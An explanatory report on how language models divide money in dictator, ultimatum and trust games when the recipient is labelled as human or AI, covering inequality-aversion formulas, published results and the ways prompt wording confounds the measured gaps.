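# How language models split money and other resources with human and AI recipients

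## The games, the labels and what a gap in giving can mean

Economists study sharing by giving one person a sum of money and recording how much of it that person passes on. Researchers now run the same games on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A text prompt describes the game, and the model replies with a number for its split. The prompt can also include a recipient label, which identifies the other party as a human, a different AI system, or a second copy of the model making the split. Researchers have varied this label since 2022, and *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) is among the early reports.

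The experiments bear on whether models give humans more than they give AI systems, whether they treat an AI recipient as having no use for the money, and whether they favour their own kind. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) gives a practical reason for asking these questions: firms increasingly let models make decisions by themselves, and some of those decisions involve bargaining with people or other models. But a difference between two splits can't answer any of the three questions on its own, because several unrelated causes can produce the same difference, and the possible causes depend on the game.

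### Three ways to divide ten dollars

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. A dictator with $10 might give away $3 and keep $7, which ends the game. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) point out in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* that the recipient does nothing, so the dictator's choice depends only on the dictator's preferences and not on guesses about how the other player will act. A purely self-interested dictator keeps all $10. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) therefore argue in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* that any gift suggests a motive other than self-interest if the dictator knows that the two will never meet again.

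The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If the proposer offers $4 out of $10 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $6 and the responder gets $4. Experimenters either show the responder an actual offer or ask in advance for an acceptance threshold, the smallest share the responder would take. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible.

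In a third-party division, the divider splits money between two recipients and keeps none of it. For example, someone might split $10 by giving $6 to a person and $4 to an AI system. Self-interest cannot affect the split, so the split shows only how the divider ranks the two recipients. It cannot show generosity in the ordinary sense, because the divider gives nothing up.

In a prompt, these games take only a few lines. The dictator prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as a decision maker "paired with another player" and asks for a whole number of dollars out of $100. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses every sum from $5 to $15, again in whole dollars, with several wordings for each. Such details can matter. For example, $5 can't be split evenly in whole dollars, so a model that would otherwise split evenly has to give 40%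 or 60%, and 60% looks more generous than equal treatment.

### How people play

In the dictator game, people give away an average of 28.3% of the money, according to Engel's meta-analysis of 616 experiments. Capraro and colleagues cite this figure and found a similar average, 30.6%, in their own collection of 94 standard dictator conditions. Few people give the average, though. In the 41 studies with full distributions, 34.7% of dictators gave nothing, 25.9% gave exactly half and 8.5% gave everything.

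Ultimatum offers are higher. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% of the sum and an average rejection rate of 16.2%. An even split is the most common offer. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tabulate nine experiments in which 71% of the 875 offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum and under 4% were below 20%.

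So the average share offered to the other player is roughly twelve percentage points higher when that player has a veto. This comparison is rough because the two averages come from different experiments with different people. But it fits the usual explanation, which Oosterbeek and colleagues repeat, that proposers care somewhat about fairness and also expect a responder to reject a small offer.

These benchmarks need care when the player is a language model. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded experiments with hypothetical money, but the $10 in a model's prompt is normally hypothetical. Dictator giving is also more sensitive to the game's design than the 28% figure suggests. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) found Engel's results robust with one important exception, the effect of letting dictators take money as well as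 give it. In eight such experiments that Capraro and colleagues collected, dictators on average took money from the recipient. Some of the apparent generosity in the standard game may be a response to having no option to take.

### The label and the two gaps

The share given is the percentage of the sum that goes to the other party. From it come the two quantities that matter here.

- The human–AI gap is the share given to a human minus the share given to an AI, in percentage points. A model that gives $5 of $10 to a human and $3 to an AI has a gap of +20. Positive means that the human gets more.
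- The own-kind gap is the share given to the same model minus the share given to a different AI. If the model gives a copy of itself $4 and a rival company's model $3, the gap is +10.

In a dictator or ultimatum game, each gap comes from comparing two prompts that should differ only in the label. In a third-party division, both recipients can appear in one prompt. The $6 and $4 in the earlier example would then give a human–AI gap of +20.

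If a model gives 50% to humans and 30% to AI systems, it may be giving humans extra or holding something back from AI systems. An unlabelled prompt, such as the one with "another player", provides a baseline that helps to separate these explanations. If the model gives the unlabelled player 30%, the human label raised the gift, and if it gives 50%, the AI label lowered it. The baseline is imperfect because a model may well assume that an unlabelled player is a person, as most of the published instructions for these games intend.

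The wording of the labels determines which gap an experiment can measure. When the model plays for itself, Araujo and Uhlig describe the other side as either "a person" or "another artificial intelligence model". The second phrase could mean a rival's system or an identical copy, so the splits made under it can help measure the human–AI gap but not an own-kind gap. The model acts for itself in half of their prompts and advises a user who has $10 to divide in the other half. A low offer to an AI means something different in the advisory prompts, because every dollar the AI receives there comes from a human.

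### What a label can change

Suppose an experiment finds a positive human–AI gap. One explanation is regard: the model puts more weight on a human's getting something than on an AI's getting it. This is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether models care more about humans. ("Regard" and "belief" are shorthand here for what the split responds to, and nothing in the argument requires a model to have feelings.)

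The gap could equally come from a belief about use. A model could value humans and AI systems equally and still conclude that money is of no use to a program with no bank account and nothing to buy. In this report, a recipient has a stake if it has some use for, or interest in, the resource being divided. The divider may also lack a stake. A model that puts no value on its own share loses nothing it values by giving everything away, so its gift reveals little about its willingness to sacrifice.

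In the ultimatum game, a gap in offers can also come from expected rejection. A proposer that expects people to refuse low offers and machines to accept them will offer people more, regardless of which it favors.

In-group favouritism means giving more to members of one's own group because they are members. A model's group is harder to identify, because it could belong to more than one. A model that treats AI systems in general as its group would show a negative human–AI gap. A model that treats only its own copies as its group would show a positive own-kind gap and perhaps no preference between humans and unrelated AI systems. A model that writes from a human point of view, as nearly all of its training text does, could favour humans as its in-group.

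Another possibility is that the model has no view of the recipient and is following a learned script about how to treat people. Developers fine-tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters score answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they score highly. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this training produces some of the generosity they see. Capraro and colleagues suspect that it also explains GPT-4's errors in predicting how people had played the 94 standard dictator conditions. GPT-4 put average giving at 42.4%, about twelve points too high, and predicted that 21.6% of people would give everything, when 8.5% did. Neither paper tests this explanation against a model without that training, so it remains a guess. Whatever their cause, the errors suggest that a model trying to imitate a person might give far more than people do.

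People follow scripts as well. Capraro and colleagues describe six versions of an all-or-nothing dictator game that had identical payoffs and differed only in the verb. When the verb was "boost", 5% of participants chose the altruistic option, compared with 29% when it was "steal". If the human and AI prompts in a label experiment also differ in some other word, that word could therefore explain some or all of a gap in giving.

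Regard, use, membership and script can each affect giving in all three games, and changing the recipient's label changes all four at once. To separate them, researchers have to keep the label fixed and vary something else in the prompt, such as a sentence about what the recipient will do with the money. Expected rejection, however, can be removed just by choosing a game in which the recipient can't reject the offer.

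### Why dislike of inequality stops at half

Fehr and Schmidt proposed what is probably the simplest way to write down a taste for fairness. Let x be a player's own money and y the other player's. The player's utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The α term measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and the β term measures how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that players dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β is at least 0 and below 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would throw away a dollar just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible.

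Now take a dictator with a sum of 1 who gives away a share s, so that x = 1 − s and y = s. Up to an even split the dictator is ahead, the α term is zero, and

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

This is a straight line in s. If β is above 1/2, it rises up to the even split, so the dictator gives half. If β is below 1/2, it falls from the start, so the dictator gives nothing. With $10 and β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and an even split is worth 5. With β = 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6 and an even split is still worth 5.

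Past the even split the dictator is behind, and

U = (1 − s) − α(2s − 1)

which falls with every further dollar, whatever α is. Each one costs the giver a dollar and makes the inequality worse. A dictator with α = 0.6 who gives away $7 of the $10 ends up with 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6, against 5 for the even split.

Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the half-or-nothing prediction is wrong about people. They cite an experiment in which about 20% of dictators gave nothing, about 20% gave half, and the remaining 60% gave something in between. To account for this, they let the discomfort of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the size of the lead, so that a small gift relieves much of it and the best gift can fall anywhere between nothing and half. Even with this change, dislike of unequal money never explains giving more than half, in people or in models. The 8.5% of human dictators who gave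 everything away had some other reason, and a model that gives a recipient 70% also needs another explanation, such as plain altruism or a script.

A label can enter this formula through β. Fehr and Schmidt note that a person's dislike of inequality probably differs between a personal matter with a friend and a business deal with a stranger, so β can depend on who the other party is. A model with a β of 0.6 towards humans and 0.4 towards AI systems would give humans half and AI systems nothing, a gap of 50 points. With values of 0.9 and 0.6, the gap would be zero, even though the values are further apart. The size of a human–AI gap is therefore a poor measure of how much higher a model's β is for humans.

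A belief about whether the recipient can use the money can produce the same result with no difference in regard. Fehr and Schmidt did not have such recipients in mind, but their model is easy to extend. If money is worthless to the recipient, y is zero whatever the dictator gives. The dictator's utility becomes (1 − β)(1 − s), which falls with every dollar given for any β below 1. A model with a β of 0.9 towards everybody would give a human half and give nothing to an AI that has no use for money. If dollars are worth something to the recipient but less than to the giver, the same kind of belief can push a gift past half, because the dictator evens out what the money is worth. A recipient who gets half as much good from each dollar needs $6.67 of the $10 to benefit equally, and a dictator with β above two-thirds would give that much. A 50-point gap in a dictator game is therefore compatible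 with either equal or unequal regard.

The formula gives no guidance on third-party division. Fehr and Schmidt's version for more than two players averages the player's discomfort over comparisons with each of the others and ignores inequality among those others. A divider who gets none of the $10 is behind the two recipients by a combined $10, or $5 on average, however the money is split, so the loss is always 5α. The divider is therefore indifferent between $5 and $5, $9 and $1, and every other split. When a model divides money evenly between two strangers, the explanation must be something this theory leaves out, either a concern for fairness between other parties or a habit of splitting evenly.

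### How expected rejection creates a gap

The same formula explains why responders turn money down. A responder offered a share s below half gets s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and zero from rejecting, so the acceptance threshold is α/(1 + 2α). An α of 1/3 gives a threshold of 20%, and an α of 0.75 gives 30%. The threshold rises towards 50% as α grows but never reaches it, so no responder of this type refuses an even split.

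A proposer usually does not know the threshold. Let F(s) be the chance that the other side accepts a share s. A proposer who wants only money chooses s to maximise

(1 − s)·F(s)

that is, the share it keeps times the chance of keeping it. Raising the offer makes the first factor smaller and the second larger.

Suppose the proposer believes that human thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 50%. Then F(s) = 2s up to one half, and every offer from there on is certain to succeed. The product 2s(1 − s) rises until s = 1/2 and the payoff falls afterwards, so the best offer to a human is 50%. Suppose it also believes that AI thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10%. Then F(s) = 10s up to one tenth, with certain acceptance above that, and the best offer to an AI is 10%. With $10 on the table the numbers look like this:

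| Offer | Chance a human accepts | Expected money kept, human responder | Chance an AI accepts | Expected money kept, AI responder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.50 | 10% | $0.95 | 50% | $4.75 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 100% | **$9.00** |
| $2 | 40% | $3.20 | 100% | $8.00 |
| $3 | 60% | $4.20 | 100% | $7.00 |
| $4 | 80% | $4.80 | 100% | $6.00 |
| $5 | 100% | **$5.00** | 100% | $5.00 |
| $6 | 100% | $4.00 | 100% | $4.00 |

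The human–AI gap is 40 points, even though this proposer has no regard for anybody. The thresholds are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the proposer believes that thresholds are spread evenly between zero and some maximum no higher than 50%, its best offer is that maximum, and the gap is the difference between the maximums for humans and AIs. Araujo and Uhlig use an even simpler version to calculate how much money their models give up. They set the human threshold at a flat 25%, so the best offer to a human is 25%.

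If the proposer has some regard for recipients, with the same β between 0 and 1/2 towards humans and AI systems, its best offers are still 50% to humans and 10% to AI systems. The offers are the same if β is 0.1 towards humans and 0.4 towards AI systems, so a proposer with more regard for AI systems can still offer humans 40 percentage points more. The gap closes once β towards AI systems exceeds 1/2, because the proposer then prefers an even split with them, and it already offers humans half.

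The own-kind gap has a similar weakness in this game. A model can guess a copy's threshold more accurately than another AI's, because it can use its own. If it would accept 1%, it can offer its copy 1% and offer an unfamiliar AI more to be safe. This produces a negative own-kind gap even if the model doesn't dislike its own kind.

The dictator game removes F(s) from the problem. The giver keeps 1 − s whatever the recipient thinks of the split, so beliefs about what humans and machines will accept don't affect the payoff. That makes it the cleaner test of generosity, although a belief that AI systems have no use for money can still produce a gap in giving.

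Some experiments called ultimatum games are closer to the dictator game, because the proposer has no financial reason to fear a refusal. In the variant that Chan and colleagues used, only the responder loses money when it rejects an offer, and the proposer keeps its share. They chose this variant because they struggled to invent everyday stories in which the proposer would lose its money too. Offers in this variant are therefore not comparable with offers in the standard ultimatum game.

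## Dictator games: what models give when the recipient cannot refuse

Few researchers have run dictator games that vary whether the recipient is a human or an AI system. Johnson and Obradovich ran the most direct experiment, also one of the oldest, in December 2022 and described it in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*. The most capable model they tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave more to AI recipients than to a human. A later experiment with a different game found the opposite in most of its models. Neither result is a good guide to current models, but both experiments are worth examining in detail because a new one could easily repeat their mistakes.

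### Five recipients in 2022

Johnson and Obradovich first tested whether the models would pick the highest payoff when no one else was involved, since a program that completes text might not choose more over less. text-davinci-003 picked the highest payoff in 92% of trials.

The check rules out the possibility that the model seems generous only because it can't tell a big payoff from a small one and gives amounts more or less at random. It doesn't show whether the payoff was worth anything to the model. People usually write as if more money is better than less, and a model that continues such text will pick the larger amount whether or not it has any use for the money.

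In the dictator game, the model divided tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and OpenAI charges its customers by the token, so they have a cash value. There were five recipients: three other AI models, the experimenter himself, and an anonymous charity. The study comprises 19,820 decisions. These are the median shares that text-davinci-003 gave:

| Recipient | Median share given |
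| --- | --- |
| Other AI models | 32–36% |
| Anonymous charity | 24% |
| Human experimenter | 22% |

The AI recipients therefore got 10 to 14 percentage points more than the human, or roughly one and a half times as much.

text-davinci-003 was also the most generous model in the study, and Johnson and Obradovich describe its rate of sharing as similar to people's. The human average of 28.3% does fall between its lowest and highest medians. But people's gifts cluster at nothing and at half, so their average is a poor description of what a typical person does. A model can land near it without giving in the way that people do.

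Johnson and Obradovich published a journal version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, titled *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models*. The original title attributed altruistic behaviour to an artificial agent. The new title is more careful and probably describes the experiment better, because the experiment had a program complete a text with a number.

### What changed along with the label

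The prompts for human and AI recipients differed in more than the label. With an AI recipient, the experimenter would use the tokens with that model. With the experimenter as recipient, he would keep their cash value. So the label changed, and so did the fate of the tokens. A giver with equal regard for humans and AI systems might still prefer the first arrangement, because it puts the tokens to their ordinary use instead of turning them into a researcher's pocket money. (Whether tokens are worth anything to an AI recipient is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

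It isn't clear that the AI recipients received anything. The experimenter controls the tokens in both cases, and either spends them on queries to another model or cashes them in. One could fairly describe this as comparing gifts to a researcher's work with gifts to the researcher personally. If so, the gap of −10 to −14 points has little to do with whether the recipient is human or AI.

The researcher's private gain is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the charity got only 24%, about the same as the experimenter, and nobody would expect a charity to pocket the money. But the 24% is a weak guide to what the model would have given an ordinary person. A charity isn't an individual human, and this one was anonymous, so the model couldn't judge whether it did any good.

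The experimenter is also a strange choice of human recipient. In a typical dictator game with people, the recipient is another participant who could just as easily have been the dictator. Here the experimenter supplied the tokens, so giving him some amounts to returning part of the endowment, and even a generous dictator might see no reason to do that.

All three AI recipients were weaker models from OpenAI, which also made text-davinci-003. text-davinci-003 might have given them more because they were AI systems, because they were weaker, or because they came from the same company. The experiment included no rival company's model and no second copy of text-davinci-003, so it can't measure an own-kind gap (see the section on whether models favour their own kind).

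There was also no unlabelled recipient among the five to serve as a baseline.

Johnson and Obradovich treat the comparison by recipient as exploratory, meaning that they had not set out to test a prediction about it. The ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, the usual worry when researchers look at many comparisons, because it comes from thousands of decisions. The weakness is in the prompts, which differ in more than one way. More decisions would give a more precise estimate of how text-davinci-003 answers these prompts, but would not show which of the differences between them matters.

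A minimal pair, two prompts that are identical except for the one thing under study, can isolate the effect of the recipient label. One prompt might call the recipient "a human" and the other "an AI model", with the same sentence in both about what the recipient may do with the tokens. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* also uses minimal pairs in a dictator game, but to find which parts of a model's internal computation produce altruistic choices.

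### A trust game with the opposite result

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) also compared human and AI recipients, but in the trust game. One player, the sender, starts with $10 and gives any part of it to the other. The experimenter triples the gift, and the other player then decides how much to return. If the sender gives $6, the other player receives $18. The sender finishes with $13 if that player returns $9, and with $4 if that player returns nothing.

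The models included GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003, Llama 2 (an openly available model from Meta) and Vicuna, a family of open chatbots. Most of them sent more to a human than to another language model. Xie and colleagues single out the example of Vicuna-33b, which sent $0.40 more to a human and $0.84 less to a language model than it sent to an unlabelled player. The difference of $1.24 is 12.4% of the $10, so the human–AI gap is about +12 points. The gap for text-davinci-003 is about the same size in the opposite direction.

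Xie and colleagues chose Vicuna-33b to illustrate a large difference between human and AI recipients, so its results probably overstate the typical difference. In their statistical appendix, they test the difference between the trust game and a dictator game, but not the one between human and AI recipients.

Here, too, the prompts differed in more than the recipient's label. For the human recipient, Xie and colleagues kept the description of the game and added one sentence elsewhere, "The other player is a real person." For the AI recipient, they rewrote the description. They paired the sender with "a complicated **LLM**", changed the pronouns to "it", and changed the opening to "Suppose you are in an experiment". The word "complicated" might make a recipient seem unpredictable and so less worth trusting with money. The $0.40 increase for humans therefore comes from a fairly clean comparison,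 but the $0.84 decrease for language models, which makes up two-thirds of Vicuna-33b's gap, may partly reflect the other wording changes.

The models were also playing human characters. GPT-4 wrote 53 personas for the experiment, each with a name, an age, a job and a background, such as Emily Wilson, a 35-year-old teacher in Sydney. The prompts told the model to "completely forget that you are an ai model" and answer as the character. When a model in that role sends more money to a real person than to a machine, it may be giving a plausible account of how the character would behave. Any in-group favouritism here would be towards humans, the group the prompt assigned to the model. In Johnson and Obradovich's study, the model acted as an AI dividing tokens with other AI systems, so the two studies' results could both be correct.

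In a trust game, a sender who expects people to return more money than machines do will send more to people, even with equal regard for both. Expected rejection causes a similar problem in the ultimatum game.

Xie and colleagues also ran a dictator game with the same tripling but no chance of repayment, which provides some evidence of how much expected returns matter. In an earlier study that they use for comparison, people sent an average of $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30. The prospect of repayment added $2.40 to what people sent but only $0.60 to what GPT-4 sent. For Vicuna-33b, the two games did not differ significantly (p = 0.33). These models seem to send most of their money for reasons other than repayment, so expected repayment is a less convincing explanation of their human–AI gaps than it would be for people. It could still contribute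 to those gaps, because a non-significant difference can be real and the AI label may have changed what the models expected.

In the dictator version, GPT-4 gave an average of $6.30 out of $10. The gift was tripled, so GPT-4 kept $3.70 and the recipient got $18.90. A gift of $2.50 would have left both players with $7.50, so Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality can't explain giving more than that. A sender might give more to increase the total, because each dollar given adds $2 to what the players have between them. The total is fixed in an ordinary dictator game, which rules out this motive, so the $6.30 isn't comparable to giving 63% in that game.

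Xie and colleagues' results for gender suggest that a label easily changes these amounts. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more to a player described as female than to an unlabelled one, and $0.21 less to a player described as male, a difference of $0.76 between two groups of humans. Vicuna-33b's difference of $1.24 between humans and language models is larger, but not by enough to need a special theory about how models view AI systems.

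### What models give an undescribed recipient

Most of the available dictator game results for newer models come from prompts that include no information about the recipient. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) ran both games on ten models. They adapted the instructions from an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India, where low wages made it affordable to offer people very large sums. The amounts were 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 rupees. Half of the prompts gave the model existing wealth of 493 rupees and half gave it none. They ran each combination of amount and wealth 150 times, which produced about 1,500 dictator decisions per model.

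The table shows the average share given in the dictator game across the five amounts, with the lowest and highest averages for any one amount. The last column shows the same average for ultimatum offers.

| Model | Dictator game, average | Dictator game, range across amounts | Ultimatum game, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48–50% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 43–48% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 20–50% | 37% |
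| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 25–47% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 13–47% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 13–34% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 6–21% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 0.5–14% | 2% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 0–10% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0–0.1% | 4% |

Two of the model names that Polachek and colleagues use are doubtful, because the technical identifiers they list for "GPT-5.1" and "Opus 4.1" belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

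The ten models gave about 25% on average, close to the human figure of 28.3%. The match is partly a coincidence, since individual models ranged from giving nothing to giving half. No model gave more than half on average for any amount, so a dislike of inequality could explain every model's giving. It could not explain the largest gifts in the trust game.

The share given does not rise or fall steadily across model generations. Among OpenAI's models, it rises from 15% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 49% for GPT-4, then falls to 34% for the newest. Google's later model gave more than its earlier one. Two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus model, have identifiers dated about a month apart, yet one gave 41% and the other 3%. One wouldn't expect such a gap if training on human ratings made chatbots generous in any simple way.

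Reasoning before answering may reduce giving. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought before answering, gave almost nothing in 1,500 decisions. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment, and the reasoning models consistently cooperated less. But reasoning can't be the only cause of low giving, since Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 7% without it.

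The size of the amount also affected models in odd ways. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20 rupees and of 200 rupees in all 300 decisions at each amount. It gave exactly 20% of 2,000 rupees, again every time, but half of 200,000. This pattern is hard to explain as a preference about fairness. Because the decisions didn't vary, the 300 at one amount also provide about as much information as a single one.

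Five of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested gave more in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game. GPT-4, for example, gave 49% to a recipient who had to accept but offered 22% to one who could refuse, whereas people offer more when the recipient can refuse. A heading in the paper's summary table reverses the models' results, but the text and detailed figures match the description here. The researchers conclude that these five models fail to distinguish a game with retaliation from one without.

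The instructions are another possible explanation. Both prompts state that a proposer who wants as much money as possible should offer the minimum. The ultimatum prompt also explains at some length that a low offer is safe because a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. A model that is easily persuaded by its instructions would offer less after reading this longer argument, even if it understood the veto. Polachek and colleagues kept the argument in all their ultimatum prompts, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

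### How far the wording moves the numbers

Andersen and colleagues wrote their instructions to elicit low offers, and the villagers who read them offered an average of 19% in the ultimatum game, less than half of the 40.4% in Oosterbeek and colleagues' collection. The villagers also faced much larger sums than usual, so the wording may not account for all of the difference. They didn't play a dictator game, so the dictator column in the table has no human benchmark. A model that gives 15% after reading that it should give the minimum isn't necessarily stingier than a person who gives 28% without that instruction.

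GPT-3.5 Turbo gave very different amounts under two sets of instructions. *Prompting Fairness* (Henry, 2024) had it divide $100 in each of 70 rounds of a dictator game. It gave exactly $50 in 56 rounds and $44.58 on average. With Polachek and colleagues' instructions, it gave 15%. The difference of about 30 percentage points is more than twice either human–AI gap above, though the two studies may not have used the same version of the model, and Henry's later rounds added personas and a history of earlier play.

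Henry's experiment varied the recipient's wealth but not whether the recipient was a human or an AI. Playing as a rancher, the model gave a millionaire less than half in eight of ten rounds. It gave a recipient in need $80 in one round and all $100 in another. Playing as a human resources executive, it gave the millionaire less than half in six of ten rounds and always gave the needy recipient exactly $50. These results are rough, with ten rounds per combination, but they suggest that a model's giving can respond to the recipient's need, which is one of the things an AI label might change.

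Polachek and colleagues also found large effects from details that should matter little. All of their ultimatum prompts opened with an instruction to respond as if human, and a second version repeated it near the end. According to their regression, the repetition raised Kimi K1.5's offers by 30 points, the Opus model's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7. Existing wealth of 493 rupees lowered the offers of GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 by about 15 points each. Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth on people.

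In one published chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 has 20 rupees to divide in an ultimatum game and interprets its instructions in conflicting ways. The reasoning goes back and forth between 1 rupee, described as what the instructions recommend, and 5, 8 or 10, described as what a human might offer. It considers whether the user wants the game-theory answer or a human one, and settles on 5 without much conviction. Much of the reasoning is about how to interpret the prompt and rather little about what the other player deserves, though it may not reflect everything that determined the offer.

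Other recent work also finds that giving depends on the framing. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) report that most models favour equal splits in dictator-style games. They fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the choices and found a stronger dislike of inequality than experiments usually find in people. This looks inconsistent with the wide range in Polachek and colleagues' table, though a prompt that recommends the minimum could well account for the difference. Cook and colleagues could also shift the models' choices, for example by leaving out the usual cues that the allocation involves other people. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) also evaluates models in dictator games. Its preprint (Ma, 2024) describes large differences between models and between prompts, with no clear pattern.

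Calling these recipients "unlabelled" is slightly misleading, at least in Polachek and colleagues' study. They paired the model with "another participant", promised payment in cash and asked for a human's answer, so the natural reading is that one person is dividing money with another. The shares in the table are therefore closer to a model's imitation of how people give to other people than to a neutral baseline. They can't show what the same model would do as an AI system, and they are no evidence of what it would give to an AI recipient.

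If repeating a sentence can move an offer by 15 to 30 points, a human–AI gap of 10 to 14 points between differently worded prompts is weak evidence that a model holds any view about humans or AI systems. This applies to both Johnson and Obradovich's negative gap and Xie and colleagues' positive one. A convincing label experiment would need several matched versions of each prompt, and the gap would have to have the same sign across most of them.

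### Which models have faced both labels

The models that have divided money or tokens with both humans and AI systems in the dictator and trust games date from 2022 and 2023. Text-davinci-003 and other early OpenAI models played the dictator game, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003, Llama 2 and Vicuna played the trust game. No published dictator game appears to have used both labels with a model released since the start of 2024. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have been tested with an undescribed participant, but not with a recipient labelled as human or AI. The newest model in Polachek and colleagues' study dates from November 2025, so the study doesn't cover models released in 2026.

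Labeling the recipient as human or AI in the existing prompts would not be enough to fill the gap for every model. DeepSeek-R1 already gives nothing to an undescribed participant, so an AI label could not lower its gift, and finding no difference would not show how much it cares about either kind of recipient. GPT-4 poses a similar problem because it gives almost exactly half, and in Fehr and Schmidt's formula a giver can care noticeably more about humans than about AI systems and still split evenly with both. To detect a difference in such models, an experimenter could vary the cost of giving, for instance by making each dollar given worth 50 cents or two dollars to the recipient, and see whether a model stops giving to an AI at a lower cost than to a human.

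## Ultimatum offers to humans and to AI models

The evidence on recipient labels is better for the ultimatum game than for the dictator game, mainly because Araujo and Uhlig tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with closely matched prompts for human and AI responders. Four of the six offered more to a person than to an AI when playing for themselves. But in three models the gap appears to reverse at some amount between $10 and $10,000, and in one it reverses when the money belongs to a user. Part of the gap could also arise because the models expect people and AIs to reject offers at different rates.

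### The prompts and the models

In two of the four proposer prompts, the model plays for itself and has $10 to divide with either "a person" or "another artificial intelligence model". Both include the rules and a question about how much the model proposes and why. In the other two, a user asks for help with "an economic problem", which is how much to propose when dividing $10 with someone else or with an AI model.

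Araujo and Uhlig ran each prompt with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, which makes 16 combinations per model. They started with 100 repetitions of each combination and cut this to 50 after finding that the answers varied little. The model had no memory of earlier repetitions.

Five of the models are open and ran on a consumer notebook computer: Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 7B, and a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The DeepSeek model is a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, which gave almost nothing in the dictator game. GPT-5 mini ran on OpenAI's servers.

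When the model plays for itself, the human and AI prompts differ only in the words for the other party, which is a clear improvement on the dictator and trust experiments from 2022 and 2023. However, the phrase "another artificial intelligence model" implies that the model is itself an AI, while "a person" does not. A model might therefore answer the human version more as a human player would, and some of the gap between the two versions could come from this change in its own role. Starting both prompts with "You are an AI model" would remove this difference.

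A more awkward problem is that the prompt and the answer format use "distribute" differently. In the prompt it refers to the whole sum ("You have $10 to distribute"), but in the answer format it refers only to the responder's share, and the amount to keep has its own field. A model that applied the first meaning to its answer would enter 0 to keep and 10 to distribute, and would be recorded as giving everything away. Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers whose two amounts did not add up to the total, but that check would not catch this mistake. The problem matters most for Llama 3.3, whose offers to an AI are close to 100%.

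### What the models offered

The table shows each model's average offer across all prompts and sums, and its human–AI gap in percentage points. The gaps come from a regression that adjusts for the sum. The gaps in the last column are calculated from the regression's published coefficients.

| Model | Average offer | Gap, acting for itself | Gap, advising a user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +10.7 | +2.8 |
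| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −7.5 | −39.7 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 33.1% | +20.0 | +36.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −21.7 | +14.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +15.0 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | +32.5 | +1.4 |

People offer about 40% on average. Llama 3.3's average is the closest to that, but only because it offers far more than people do when it plays for itself and far less when it advises a user. Mistral and Llama 3.2 offer well over half on average, which people rarely do.

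The offers behind each gap can be calculated from the same regression, here at the middle of the range of sums. Playing for itself, GPT-5 mini offered about 7% to an AI and 18% to a person. DeepSeek offered 30% to an AI and 50% to a person. A proposer that cared only about money could make such offers if it expected people to reject small shares more often than AI systems do, so neither gap is good evidence of regard for humans.

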